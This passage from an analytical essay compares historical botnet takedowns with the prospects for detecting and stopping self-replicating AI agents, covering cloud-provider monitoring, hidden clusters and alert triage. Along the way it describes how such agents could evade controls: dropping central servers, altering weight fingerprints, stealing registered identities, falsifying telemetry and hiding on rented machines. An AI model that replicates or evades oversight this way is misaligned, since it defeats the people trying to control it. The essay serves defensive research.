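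No single action ended Mirai. It held 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, reached 600,000 in late November after someone added an attack on a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The November spike faded after the German provider Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. Three network operators, one in Vietnam and two in Latin America, accounted for 30 per cent of the total fall. One of them, Telefónica Colombia, lost 98.5 per cent of its infections. Antonakakis and colleagues infer that some operators had taken action, though they could not confirm what it was.

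Mirai's author had meanwhile published its source code on a hacking forum, on 30 September 2016, and others soon ran their own versions. The researchers found 33 sets of control servers with nothing in common. Three weeks after the release, the largest of these botnets attacked Dyn, a company that translates domain names into addresses, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter unreachable for many people.

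The journalist Brian Krebs, whose site was one of Mirai's first targets, spent hundreds of hours identifying its author and published a name in January 2017. The man he named and two others later pleaded guilty, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. In February 2017, police arrested the man behind the attack on Deutsche Telekom's routers. By then Mirai's code had been public for months, and no arrest could take it out of circulation. In July 2026, nearly ten years after the code's release, the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a network that relayed its customers' traffic through other people's devices. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links NetNut to infections with variants of Mirai.

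### Emotet, which the police removed and its operators rebuilt

Emotet spread mainly through email attachments that a person had to open, so it was less of a worm than Conficker or Mirai. Its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. Emotet changed its code each time it was called up, which made it hard for antivirus software to match it against known samples.

Emotet depended on several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, after a two-year investigation in eight countries (DW, *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware*, 2021), police took control of those servers from the inside. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that seemed to have been infected in the previous ten months. They replaced the Emotet program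 on the servers with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals.

Once the police held Emotet's servers, they could send instructions to every infected machine that connected to them, which Conficker's encryption had prevented defenders from doing. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the police used this access to make Emotet uninstall itself when each computer's clock reached 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021. The first file the police sent did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

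Emotet came back on 14 November 2021. Researchers were running automated trackers that received whatever the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, sent to infected machines. At 9:26 p.m., several trackers received a file that an automated test system identified as Emotet. The researchers doubted the result because the police had taken Emotet down, so they compared the code and network traffic by hand before announcing the find in cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021). If the file's timestamp is genuine, the operators had built it 36 minutes before the trackers received it.

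Emotet's operators had lost their servers and infected machines, but they could write a new version and had partners willing to distribute it. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes how they got their first new machines through TrickBot. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries by the following March. So a takedown that removed nearly every copy stopped Emotet for about ten months, and the botnet needed a few more months to regrow to a serious size.

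### Television boxes and a software registry

Aisuru and Kimwolf were botnets of household devices that broke records for flooding websites with traffic. Kimwolf ran on Android devices, many of them cheap television boxes. CyberScoop reports that it spread quickly after its operators learned to abuse residential proxy networks, which pass customers' traffic through home internet connections. These networks let the operators reach devices that a home router would normally shield from the internet.

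On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized domains and virtual servers belonging to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets and two others. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) puts the total at more than three million devices. Such counts remain uncertain, and the security company Akamai, which helped with the operation, estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf had anywhere from one to four million. Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator on 20 May, two months after the seizure and about three months after KrebsOnSecurity named him.

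It is too early to say how much this achieved. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reports that DDoS attacks in Russia did not ease afterwards, but the claim comes from a company that sells DDoS protection.

The Shai-Hulud worm spread in September 2025 through npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download code packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for passwords and keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it released infected versions of that developer's packages, and other developers then installed those. Programmers noticed odd releases, and security companies that run automatic scans of new packages traced more of them. GitHub, the company that runs npm, deleted more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known signs of the worm.

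That stopped the first outbreak within days, much faster than any of the botnet takedowns, because one company controlled the only route the worm used to spread. But GitHub could not clean developers' machines, and developers had to replace any stolen keys themselves. A modified version appeared in November 2025 and infected hundreds more packages.

### What the machines did and what people did

In all these cases, automated systems did most of the detection and nearly all the counting, which no human team could have done by hand. Honeypots and network telescopes registered Conficker overnight, trackers caught Emotet's return within the hour, and sinkholes logged millions of machines a day.

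People chose the chokepoint and obtained the authority to use it. Someone had to work out that Conficker's lists of domain names were predictable, persuade ICANN to waive its fees, and ask the Chinese authorities to block names under .cn. Police and prosecutors in eight countries had to agree on a plan for Emotet. Software often carried out the decision, as when registries automated the blocking of names or Emotet's update system delivered the police file. Deciding was the slow part, taking days for Shai-Hulud, about ten weeks for Conficker and two years for Emotet.

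People also corrected the automated results. The Conficker group sometimes found that a domain name on the worm's list already belonged to a legitimate website. One of the names for 13 March 2009 belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose site could have slowed or failed under traffic from millions of infected machines. Members had to research each case before shutting down a site, and they still shut down a few innocent ones by mistake and had to restore them.

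Automated detection worked partly because these programs were conspicuous. Mirai probed addresses at random, and the researchers' network telescope covered about one address in 900, so a device sending ten probes a second would have hit it about every 90 seconds. An AI agent that picks its targets and tries 300 machines inside one company's network might never send a packet to a telescope. Honeypots would still work if the agent mistook one for a real machine. Botnets such as Aisuru also drew attention because their operators used them for enormous attacks, but an agent that only copied itself would not give that warning.

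### Whether an AI agent would have the same chokepoints

The older chokepoints fit some AI agents much better than others. The main difference is between weight-carrying agents and hosted-model agents.

| Chokepoint | Earlier result | Weight-carrying agent | Hosted-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control server | Police removed Emotet through it; the operators rebuilt in ten months | Only if the copies depend on a server | Yes, the model provider's servers |
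| Domain names | Kept most Conficker machines from their author | Only if the copies need an agreed meeting place | In part; a network can block the provider's address |
| Registry | Stopped Shai-Hulud's first outbreak in days | In part, if copies download their weights from a public site | Only if it spreads through a registry |
| Patch | Reversed Mirai's spike on home routers | In part; the agent can look for another flaw | In part, for the same reason |
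| Operator's arrest | Came too late to stop Mirai's variants | Copies keep running and adapting | Copies keep running until the account closes |

#### Control servers

Computers infected with Emotet depended on its operators' servers for new instructions or code. An agent that carries its own model weights can plan its next step on the machine it has captured, or on another captured machine nearby, so there may be no central server to seize.

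The closest precedent is Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003 in which infected computers passed messages directly to one another. Authorities and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it on 31 August 2026 by using those connections against it (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). They cut off more than 15,000 computers, and CrowdStrike called it the most complex takedown it had carried out. Such networks can survive a takedown. Researchers who probed Mozi, another botnet of this kind, nearly two years after its takedown found a significant part of it still active.

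Cooperating copies of an agent may be vulnerable to a similar trick. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, each copy reserved its target so that the other copies would not attack it. A defender who captured one copy, and any keys it used to identify itself, might be able to reserve every remaining target, leaving the others nothing to attack. Their network had no defenders, so the experiment did not test this. The trick would at best slow the agent down, and the agent might notice that the reserved machines never became infected.

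An agent that runs on a hosted model depends on a central server, and the company that owns the server can be expected to cooperate. Police needed two years to get inside Emotet's servers, but a model provider can close an account in minutes once it knows which one the agent is using. This advantage is smaller if the agent holds stolen keys for several providers, because each provider must then find the stolen keys to its own service.

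#### Domain names

Conficker's list of domains gave defenders a way to cut off its updates, because the copies had to calculate in advance where to contact their author. An agent that doesn't need updates wouldn't need a contact point. If its copies do need to communicate, they could use a busy public website, which nobody would block for all users.

Copies of the agent would still have to choose the same site without communicating first. A defender with a captured copy could run the same model on the same notes and see which sites it suggests. Researchers did roughly this with Conficker's algorithm, though a model's answers vary from run to run and the algorithm's did not. Defenders could miss some sites and still limit the damage if the agent spread its choices widely. Each copy of Conficker C tried only 500 of its 50,000 domain names a day, so a single name that defenders missed would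 have reached about 1 per cent of the infected machines that day.

An agent that runs on a hosted model must connect to the model's provider, usually at an address the provider publishes. A hospital with no reason to use that AI service could block the address on its own network. But the block fails if the agent relays its requests through a machine elsewhere, and it is impractical for organisations whose staff use the same service all day.

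#### Registries

Shai-Hulud could spread from one developer to the next only by publishing on npm. An agent that breaks into machines through whatever flaws it finds has no comparable bottleneck for spreading, but it might have one for obtaining its model. Some agents that run their own model weights would download them from a public site instead of copying them from machine to machine. The site could then remove the file or look for unusual patterns among the addresses that request it.

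Removing the file would hurt every legitimate user of the model and would not affect copies of the agent that already have it, since they can pass it on. Monitoring downloads seems more promising. If 40 unrelated small businesses that had never downloaded a model before all downloaded the same large file in one week, the site hosting it would have reason to investigate.

#### Patches

When a worm relies on one flaw, a patch for that flaw stops every copy of the worm on the machines where the patch is installed. How well this worked depended on who had to install the patch. Deutsche Telekom could patch its customers' routers itself, and infections fell soon afterwards. The patch against Conficker was available before the worm existed, but millions of owners had to install it themselves, and some never did. Asghari and colleagues conclude that security updates should install by default, even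 on unlicensed copies of software.

Both kinds of AI agent can look for another way in when one closes, so no single patch would stop them. Each patch still removes some easy targets and makes the remaining attempts slower and more likely to fail.

#### Arrests

Arresting an operator has mostly prevented further harm by that person. It doesn't stop others from using code they already have, as Mirai's variants showed. Someone who built an agent that carries its own model, using published weights, could publish the rest of the agent, as Mirai's author did with Mirai's source code.

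Older malware also stops adapting when it loses its operator, but AI agents may not. Conficker's author kept responding to the defenders at first. When they blocked the domain names it used for updates, the author released a version with another way to update itself, four days after the group's public launch. After April 2009 the author stopped responding, and Conficker stopped changing. Hundreds of thousands of home machines could then stay infected for years without doing much, because nobody was sending them commands or updates. This is largely why a clean-up rate of 37 per cent a year was tolerable.

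If a million copies of a weight-carrying agent survived, each one that could still run its model could go on choosing targets, trying to exploit new flaws and reacting to defenders, even with its author in prison. Clean-up, at which the Conficker group judged itself to have failed, would then matter most. Copies of a hosted-model agent would be more like Conficker's, because they would lie dormant once every provider had cut them off.

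### Large files and slow spread as new openings

This comparison may be too gloomy, because an AI agent gives defenders openings that a small worm did not. People often discover malware when their computer slows down, and Conficker avoided notice by using little memory and bandwidth. A model with nine billion weights fills 4.5 gigabytes of memory while it runs, even in compact form, and the user of an ordinary office computer would probably complain about the slowdown.

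The weights file can also help identify the agent. If copies pass on the same file unaltered, it has the same digital fingerprint everywhere, however much the agent varies its attacks. A company could search all its machines for the fingerprints of well-known models and investigate any match on a machine that isn't supposed to run one, such as the accounts department's file server. This requires only a list of the machines that are supposed to run models, not judgement by an AI monitor. An agent could change the fingerprint by altering a single number in the file, but that wouldn't defeat a simpler check for very large files where none should be. Looking for model files is least useful on machines that normally run models, which are the ones such an agent would most want.

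Slow spread helps only if defenders notice early and already know whom to call. The 68 days between Conficker's release and the first joint mailing list would be harmless against an agent that doubles every 30 days, since one copy would become about five. If the agent doubled every three days, one copy would become more than six million in that time, provided it didn't run out of suitable machines. The group moved much faster in its second effort, when it already had a mailing list, a working relationship with ICANN and a method it had tried. It had 24 days between SRI's analysis of version C and the day the new lists took effect, enough time for one copy of the faster agent to become 256.

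Agents that use a hosted model offer fewer of these openings because their copies don't include the model's weights. However, they have to send every request to a company that might recognise it.

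## What cloud providers can see of an unwanted AI workload

An agent that can't capture enough machines with graphics processors (GPUs) might rent them from a cloud provider or break into ones that the provider's customers have already rented. Either way, the provider can switch the machines off, so it is one of the few parties that might be able to stop an agent that carries its own model weights. But the provider first has to distinguish the agent's activity from that of ordinary customers. Providers have years of practice with a similar problem, detecting criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency in the cloud, but only some of what they learned applies to AI models.

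A cloud provider sees even less of an agent whose model is hosted elsewhere. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents like those built on OpenClaw, estimates that the files defining such an agent total about 50 kilobytes and take around a second to upload. A copy can run on a cheap rented machine without a GPU.

### What providers record about their customers

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulate AI, providers already collect a name, billing address and payment card at sign-up, and log the customer's device and IP address. Customers can falsify much of this. Someone who signs up with a stolen card and the cardholder's address may look just like the cardholder.

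In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was still not final in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The rule would not have covered domestic customers or foreign providers, and some companies have rented out machines with eight data-centre GPUs without asking for identification. Strict checks might still help, because models in the 2025 RepliBench tests could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks, though a criminal who runs an agent could pass the check on its behalf.

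Billing records are more reliable, because the provider measures which hardware a customer uses and for how long. They are most useful when an intruder's usage is charged to another customer. Air and colleagues put the price of two H100 processors at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, a machine with eight would add roughly $14,000 to $23,000 to a customer's monthly bill, which a small firm would notice. A company with hundreds of rented machines might not notice a single older A100, which is enough for the smallest model that replicated in their tests and would add $720 to $1,440 a month.

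Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves their networks, and outsiders can report abuse that the providers missed. Suppose a rented machine tries thousands of passwords on a hospital's servers. The hospital's logs show the machine's address and the time, and the provider can look up which customer was using that address then. The provider doesn't need to understand what the machine was computing, but the hospital has to read its logs and complain.

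Once a provider has identified an account, it can easily act. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates cutting off an account as "highly feasible" and notes that the practice is widespread. A provider can also stop a single workload or reduce a customer's computing power while it investigates. These milder steps matter when the account belongs to a victim, since suspending a shop's whole account to remove an intruder would also take the shop offline.

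### Hidden mining as a precedent

Mining earns cryptocurrency by repeating a calculation an enormous number of times. At cloud prices the computing often costs more than the coins are worth, so criminals prefer machines that somebody else pays for. In 2021 Google examined 50 cloud machines that intruders had recently taken over and found that 86 per cent had been used for mining. SC Magazine reported that in 58 per cent of cases the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in. Google inferred that the intruders had scripted the whole process, and considered it nearly impossible for a person to step in before the mining started.

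Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cites the 86 per cent figure and introduces a scanner for cryptomining programs. Most cloud customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. A program called a hypervisor runs these machines and can read their memory from outside. The scanner works through the hypervisor, so it needs no software inside the virtual machine, where an intruder could tamper with it. It checks the memory for fingerprints of known mining programs and for fixed numbers used in mining calculations, which a program still needs if a criminal renames it.

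According to Google Cloud's documentation, the scanner checks each machine when the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that. If an intruder starts a known miner at a random moment, it will run for 15 minutes on average before the next scan. How much longer it runs depends on the customer, who receives a warning and a recommendation to fix the problem immediately. If the warning arrives on a Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the miner may run all weekend.

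The scanner can't read the memory of "confidential" virtual machines, which the processor encrypts so that even the provider can't see it. A separate daily malware scan skips disks that customers encrypt with keys they supply or manage. The mining scan focuses on programs written for Linux, and customers can turn the service off.

### Why a running model is harder to judge than a miner

Like a miner, a copy of an agent that carries its own model weights leaves traces that a provider could detect. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, newly started software for running models, and network scanning, in which a machine tries many addresses to see which respond. Their larger model had about 119 gigabytes of weights, which would take 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. The agent used several different tools to move the file and set up each copy differently,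 so a detection rule for one particular method would have missed many of the copies.

The greater difficulty is deciding whether the traces indicate an unwanted workload. A cryptocurrency miner on a company's web server is almost certainly unwanted, because hardly anybody has a good reason to run one there. But running a language model is one of the most common reasons to rent a GPU, so finding one on a rented GPU is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

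| Trace | Lawful activity that looks the same | What might tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A very large file arrives | A customer installs an open-weight model | Whether the sender had permission to log in |
| A GPU stays busy for days | A customer runs a chatbot | Little in the GPU's own readings |
| Two machines exchange steady traffic | A customer splits a model across machines | Whether both belong to the same customer |
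| A machine scans others and tries to log in | A security firm tests a client's network | Whether the client agreed to the test |

Better hardware measurements don't remove this difficulty. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier trained on nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs report every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, it distinguished training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. That could help enforce a limit on who may train large models. But a replicating agent spends most of its time on inference, so even a perfect version of this classifier would put it in the same category as lawful chatbots.

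The GPU readings a customer shares may also not be useful, because providers often divide one GPU among several customers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that this hides low-level readings and makes it hard to tell who is responsible for the use. To learn what a model is doing, the provider would have to read the prompts and outputs. Cloud contracts generally forbid that unless the customer agrees, the law requires it, or the provider needs access to keep its machines running. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that providers compete on privacy, and that some sell confidential computing because it makes such access impossible. Providers can ask customers what they plan to do, but have trouble checking the answers.

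This is why *Governing Through the Cloud* distinguishes stopping an account from stopping a model. According to the paper, providers cannot yet withdraw service from one particular model, even one that behaves like a computer worm, without observing the customer's code or data. Its proposals for classifying workloads also focus on very large customers. The US reporting threshold it discusses, since rescinded, corresponded to about 60,000 H100 processors running for 90 days. A filter set near that level would miss an agent whose copies each need one GPU.

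Providers could detect an agent more easily once somebody has captured a copy. Mining scanners work because engineers have samples of mining software, and in principle providers could use the same method to search customers' machines for an agent's harness. A fingerprint of the weights would be less useful if the agent ran a popular open-weight model, because it would also match every lawful user's copy. Before anyone has a sample, the provider's best evidence is probably the agent's attacks on other machines, but there would be no such evidence if the agent paid for its machines and broke into nothing.

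### METR's hidden clusters

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, described roughly this kind of agent in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. In its scenario, agents outside anyone's control acquire money and computing power, copy themselves, and adapt when people try to shut them down. METR argued that authorities would struggle to find hidden clusters of machines run by skilled agents.

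Later work on governance takes a similar view. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites METR's post, says a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be small enough to run on a cluster that nobody monitors. It adds that even extreme countermeasures examined by the research institute RAND might fail. These include disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and shutting down the global internet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simpler obstacle, that no party has the authority to order a shutdown everywhere. These are arguments about what could happen, and neither work tests how well investigators would do against a real hidden cluster.

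Even if nobody could remove every copy of an agent, the copies might not become numerous. An agent that runs a few dozen copies and avoids attention may be very hard to find. To pay for a hundred thousand, it would have to do a lot of work or commit a lot of crime, and any of the additional clients, payments or victims could lead investigators back to it. Authorities might also keep such agents off most of the world's GPUs without ever catching the last of them.

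### Rohlf's objections

A month before METR's post, the security researcher Chris Rohlf called autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. His essay, *AI Replication* (2024), discusses many of the same issues as the post. An agent needs computing power, and large models need particular GPUs to train and, depending on their size, to run. The agent can get these by earning or stealing money or by breaking into machines, but Rohlf saw obstacles to each.

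He thought breaking in was beyond the models of the time. No model could find and exploit flaws in real time, and an agent attacking a remote system can't study it from the inside. Internet-wide worms had also become rarer, partly because owners installed patches sooner and defenders had organised.

Later evidence has weakened this objection more than the others. In 2026 tests by Air and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues, agents broke into other machines and set up working models there. The targets were easy, so Rohlf may still be right about well-defended systems, but an agent looking for somewhere to run can choose badly defended ones.

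His point about hardware is weaker now. Air and colleagues note that a top consumer graphics card can handle models the size of Qwen3.6-27B. They still agree that suitable machines are scarce. Only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have the right GPUs, and they think that finding ones an agent can also break into is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory. Guan and colleagues' agent eased this shortage by having many weak machines share a few strong ones.

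Rohlf was less sceptical about funding than his conclusion suggests. He thought that freelance work and bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws in their software, would probably cover an agent's running costs and replication, but not the training of new models. Ransomware payments, which averaged about $5 million in 2024, could cover training but would attract the police. However, he doubted that a model could plan well enough to earn the money and spend it on computing power by itself.

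At rental prices of $1 to $2 an hour, a bounty of $20,000 would keep one copy running for 14 to 28 months. A thousand copies would cost between $720,000 and $1.44 million a month, so an average ransom would last them three and a half to seven months. But an agent that rents all its machines can't double every three days for long unless its income doubles too. Renting therefore makes it easier for an agent to persist than to spread quickly. Breaking into machines costs nothing per machine but leaves more evidence.

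The same experiments make METR's hidden clusters more plausible, since a "cluster" may now be a single rented machine. Air and colleagues' chain of four machines ran on three companies' hardware, so no single provider had records of the whole chain. But neither that experiment nor Guan and colleagues' tested whether an agent could support itself financially or stay hidden from people looking for it, which are the parts of METR's scenario that most need evidence.

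### Machines that no cloud provider watches

A company that runs its own servers can inspect them more freely than a cloud provider can inspect its customers' machines. It may read every file and prompt on them, subject to employment and privacy law, and it knows which servers should be running models. Many companies don't look closely or quickly enough. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, counting intrusions of all kinds. If copies of an agent survived for ten days on average, any agent that doubled in less than about a week would keep spreading. Google's mining scanner doesn't work on a company's own servers, because it depends on Google's hypervisor.

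Home devices usually have no administrator. The internet provider can see how much data goes in and out, and perhaps that a television box has begun contacting strangers' machines, but it can't see what the box is computing. Zhou and Freeman's tests suggest that cheap devices would run a model very slowly. Gaming computers are more attractive targets, and Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals to monitor AI chips generally leave out consumer hardware. Their own classifier also performed poorly on data-centre GPUs when trained only on consumer ones, and vice versa.

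That leaves hosts that ignore complaints and people who run their own machines for an agent. Other networks can block a host's addresses, which limits the harm its machines do but doesn't stop the copies running on them. *The Closing Window* reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and it recommends that governments track chips and steer small buyers towards renting from large data centres. A chip's own readings are weak evidence against its operator, who can forge them or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe onto the power cable of an H200 processor. Using five seconds of current measurements, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. An investigator would have to find the building and get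 inside to attach the probe.

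## Whether detection has to rely on AI

A simple script can find a large model file on a machine that shouldn't have one, and people can notice an unexpected bill for graphics processors without AI. The case for relying on AI monitors rests on four claims: that replicating agents act too fast for analysts to follow, that they behave differently on every machine, that they look like the legitimate agents around them, and that there are too few analysts to pick out the few alerts the agents cause from thousands of false ones. The first three are weaker reasons than they seem, because older tools and good records can deal with much of each problem. The fourth is a strong reason in very large networks but a weak one in small networks.

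### Speed

Measured replication takes from about an hour to several days per copy, so people often have time to respond once something alerts them, even though an agent works day and night and an analyst may need half an hour for a single alert. Many companies, however, are slow to notice an intrusion. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents for triage, cites an IBM report that put the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. In that time, an agent that doubled only once every 30 days would grow from one copy to about 260. The figure is weak evidence that analysts read alerts too slowly, though, because it includes time when there may have been no alert for them to read.

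Fixed rules are far faster than language models, which matters when detection has to happen within seconds. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, timed both in a simulated company network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Checking an event against known signatures took about a microsecond, while a language model took between 0.9 and 6 seconds per alert. The largest providers record millions of events a second. At one million events a second, a model that took 0.9 seconds per event would have to process 900,000 events at once. A simpler tool therefore has to select which events the model reads, and the model does not assess the rest.

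### New behaviour on every machine

Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the work of Guan and colleagues, gives the main argument for this claim in eNCA's interview *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026). He argues that patching a few known flaws no longer stops a worm that tailors its attack to each device, because defenders have to anticipate every flaw the device might have, including reused passwords and badly configured databases. Signatures have the same problem, and had it before worms used AI. In tests run for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in the late 1990s, signature-based detectors were far worse at finding attacks that were new to them.

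However, an agent can't vary everything. One that carries its own model weights has gigabytes of them, and running them takes memory and processor time whichever flaw it used to get in. Guan and colleagues regard their agent's regular habits, such as reusing stolen passwords and adding its own login keys to captured machines, as artefacts of a prototype, and warn that a later agent could clean logs or imitate ordinary traffic. They are probably right about the login keys, but an agent would lose more by giving up stolen passwords, because they are one of its ways into machines that have no other flaw it can use.

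An agent with full control of a machine can falsify what the machine reports about its own workload. Defenders would then need measurements from outside the machine, such as network traffic or memory contents read through a hypervisor. Agents that call a hosted model have no weights on the machine to find, so their most constant feature is their traffic to the model provider. Many lawful programs also produce such traffic.

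It isn't clear that AI monitors detect unfamiliar attacks much better. Canale wrote ten of the simulation's 26 attack types after tuning the detection rules, to test the system on attacks it had not been prepared for. The complete system, in which Google's Gemini 4 judged alerts at the last stage, found 61 per cent of attacks in one set of simulations and 57 per cent in a fresh set, but only 17 per cent of attacks of the ten new types. Gemini could judge only the alerts that earlier stages had raised. A language model that read raw telemetry might do better on new attacks, but reading everything would cost too much on the largest networks.

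### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

People debating whether fixed detection methods must fail sometimes cite a proof by Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it is a virus. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a version of itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody has written a perfect virus detector, D. An attacker can then write a program that contains D and runs it on the program's own code. The program does nothing if D classifies it as a virus, and infects another file if D doesn't. Either classification is wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist.

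This short version has a gap. If D is itself a virus, running D infects something, so the answer "virus" is correct after all. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, credits this point to a comment by Franz Steinparz. Cohen later gave a proof without this gap, based on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it for every case.

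Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a simple version of the argument that no virus detector can be perfect. Any program P can be modified so that everything it writes goes to a temporary copy of the file system, where it can't infect anything, and an infection routine runs when P finishes. The modified program behaves as a virus only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

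David Chess and Steve White later proved the stronger result that no program can recognise certain viruses that rewrite their own code without false alarms, even if the program targets just one such virus and its programmer has a sample and understands it completely.

The proofs show only that every detector makes a mistake on some program, so a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Evans notes that antivirus companies deal with this by balancing missed viruses against false alarms. The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. If the length of the virus is limited, the problem becomes solvable in principle, although no known method solves every case quickly.

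Practical tools have done well on real malware. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool that looked for general behaviour, such as a program decrypting its own code or sending mass email, instead of exact sequences of instructions. It recognised all 14 variants of the Netsky and Bagle email worms in its test. It missed a third worm, Sober, because the prototype couldn't follow calls to a particular Microsoft library, a limitation unrelated to the theory.

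The result also gives no reason to prefer AI monitors to rules. A language model is also a program, so an attacker could in principle build a virus that contradicts its verdict in the same way. Cohen expected a long contest in which any particular virus can be detected but some other virus can evade any particular detector, which describes the following four decades fairly well.

### Telling lawful agents from hostile ones

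Cohen also considered detecting viruses by what they do. He noted that viruses use the same computer services as other programs, and that those services are "legitimate in legitimate uses". By his definition, even a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) is a virus if it produces a new version of itself. AI agents make this difficulty much more common. A company's own agents may log in to servers, install software and start further agents all day, so a rule that flagged every such action would mostly flag authorised work.

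A language model can help detection by analyzing context, such as whether anyone requested the work. A register of lawful agents could replace much of this analysis. Each agent would carry an identity that its owner had registered, and defenders would concentrate on agents without one. Similarly, Rohlf suggested in 2024 that developers could build models that identify themselves to the machines they contact. He acknowledged that criminals could remove the feature or use models without it. Such evasion matters less if defenders treat a missing identity as a reason to investigate.

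Suppose a network runs 200,000 lawful agents and 100 hostile ones. Without a register, about one agent in 2,000 is hostile. If owners register 95 per cent of the lawful agents, 10,000 remain unregistered, and about one unregistered agent in 100 is hostile. If owners register 99.9 per cent, only 200 lawful agents remain unregistered, and one unregistered agent in three is hostile. A few analysts could then investigate all 300 by hand. Almost all of the benefit comes from registering the last few per cent, which are the hardest to register because they include experiments, forgotten projects and agents that staff set up without telling anyone.

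Stolen identities are the main weakness of the register. If 30 of the 100 hostile agents had taken over registered identities, a defender who ignored registered agents would miss those 30. The register would need to tie each identity to particular machines and tasks, so that a payroll agent scanning the network would still raise an alert.

Nobody seems to have tested such a register against a replicating agent, but Canale's simulation indirectly supports the idea. It included inventories of devices, services and software builds, which let the system link events from different logs to the same person or program. Passing suspicion along those links raised the detection rate for attacks that left traces in several parts of the network from 62 to 81 per cent, under the same limit on false alarms. On a real set of login records without such inventories, the methods found the test attackers within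 the false-alarm limit only once. The real records also came from a single source, so the missing inventories explain only part of the difference.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

The shortage of analysts follows from a statistical problem that Axelsson described in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, because it checks far more harmless activity than attacks. People often overlook this when they hear that a test is 99 per cent accurate.

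The share of alerts that are real is

real alerts / (real alerts + false alerts),

where the number of real alerts is the number of attacks times the detection rate, and the number of false alerts is the amount of harmless activity times the false alarm rate. Axelsson imagined a network with a few dozen workstations, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions, each affecting one event. With a perfect detection rate and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, the detector would raise two real alerts and one false one. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, there would be about 100 false alerts, and only 2 per cent of alerts would be real.

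Axelsson doubted that people would keep reading alerts of that quality. No experiments had tested this with security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. He also cited advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get around an alarm system during a building's normal operation, because staff who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax if it goes off.

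A large cloud provider faces the same problem at a greater scale. Suppose it runs ten million workloads, 100 of them hostile, and its detector flags 99 per cent of the hostile workloads and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The detector would raise 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If each alert takes half an hour to review, analysts would need about 5,050 hours, which is a day's work for more than 600 people.

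Suppose an AI monitor triages the alerts, keeping 95 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 94 true alerts and 100 false ones, and reading all 194 takes 97 hours. Twelve analysts could do this in a day, and nearly half of the alerts they read would be true. Without triage, the same team could read only 194 of the 10,099 alerts in that time. If it picked them at random, it would find about two of the hostile workloads instead of 94.

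The drawback is that the AI monitor discards about five true alerts, which no person ever sees. Together with the one hostile workload that the detector missed, this leaves about 6 per cent of hostile workloads undetected. If the workloads were copies of an agent that doubles every three days, and nothing else ever found the undetected ones, their number would double about every 50 days even if defenders removed all the others at once. The discarded alerts could do less harm if the monitor made its mistakes at random, because a second check of the same workloads might then catch them.

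#### One copy can lead to the others

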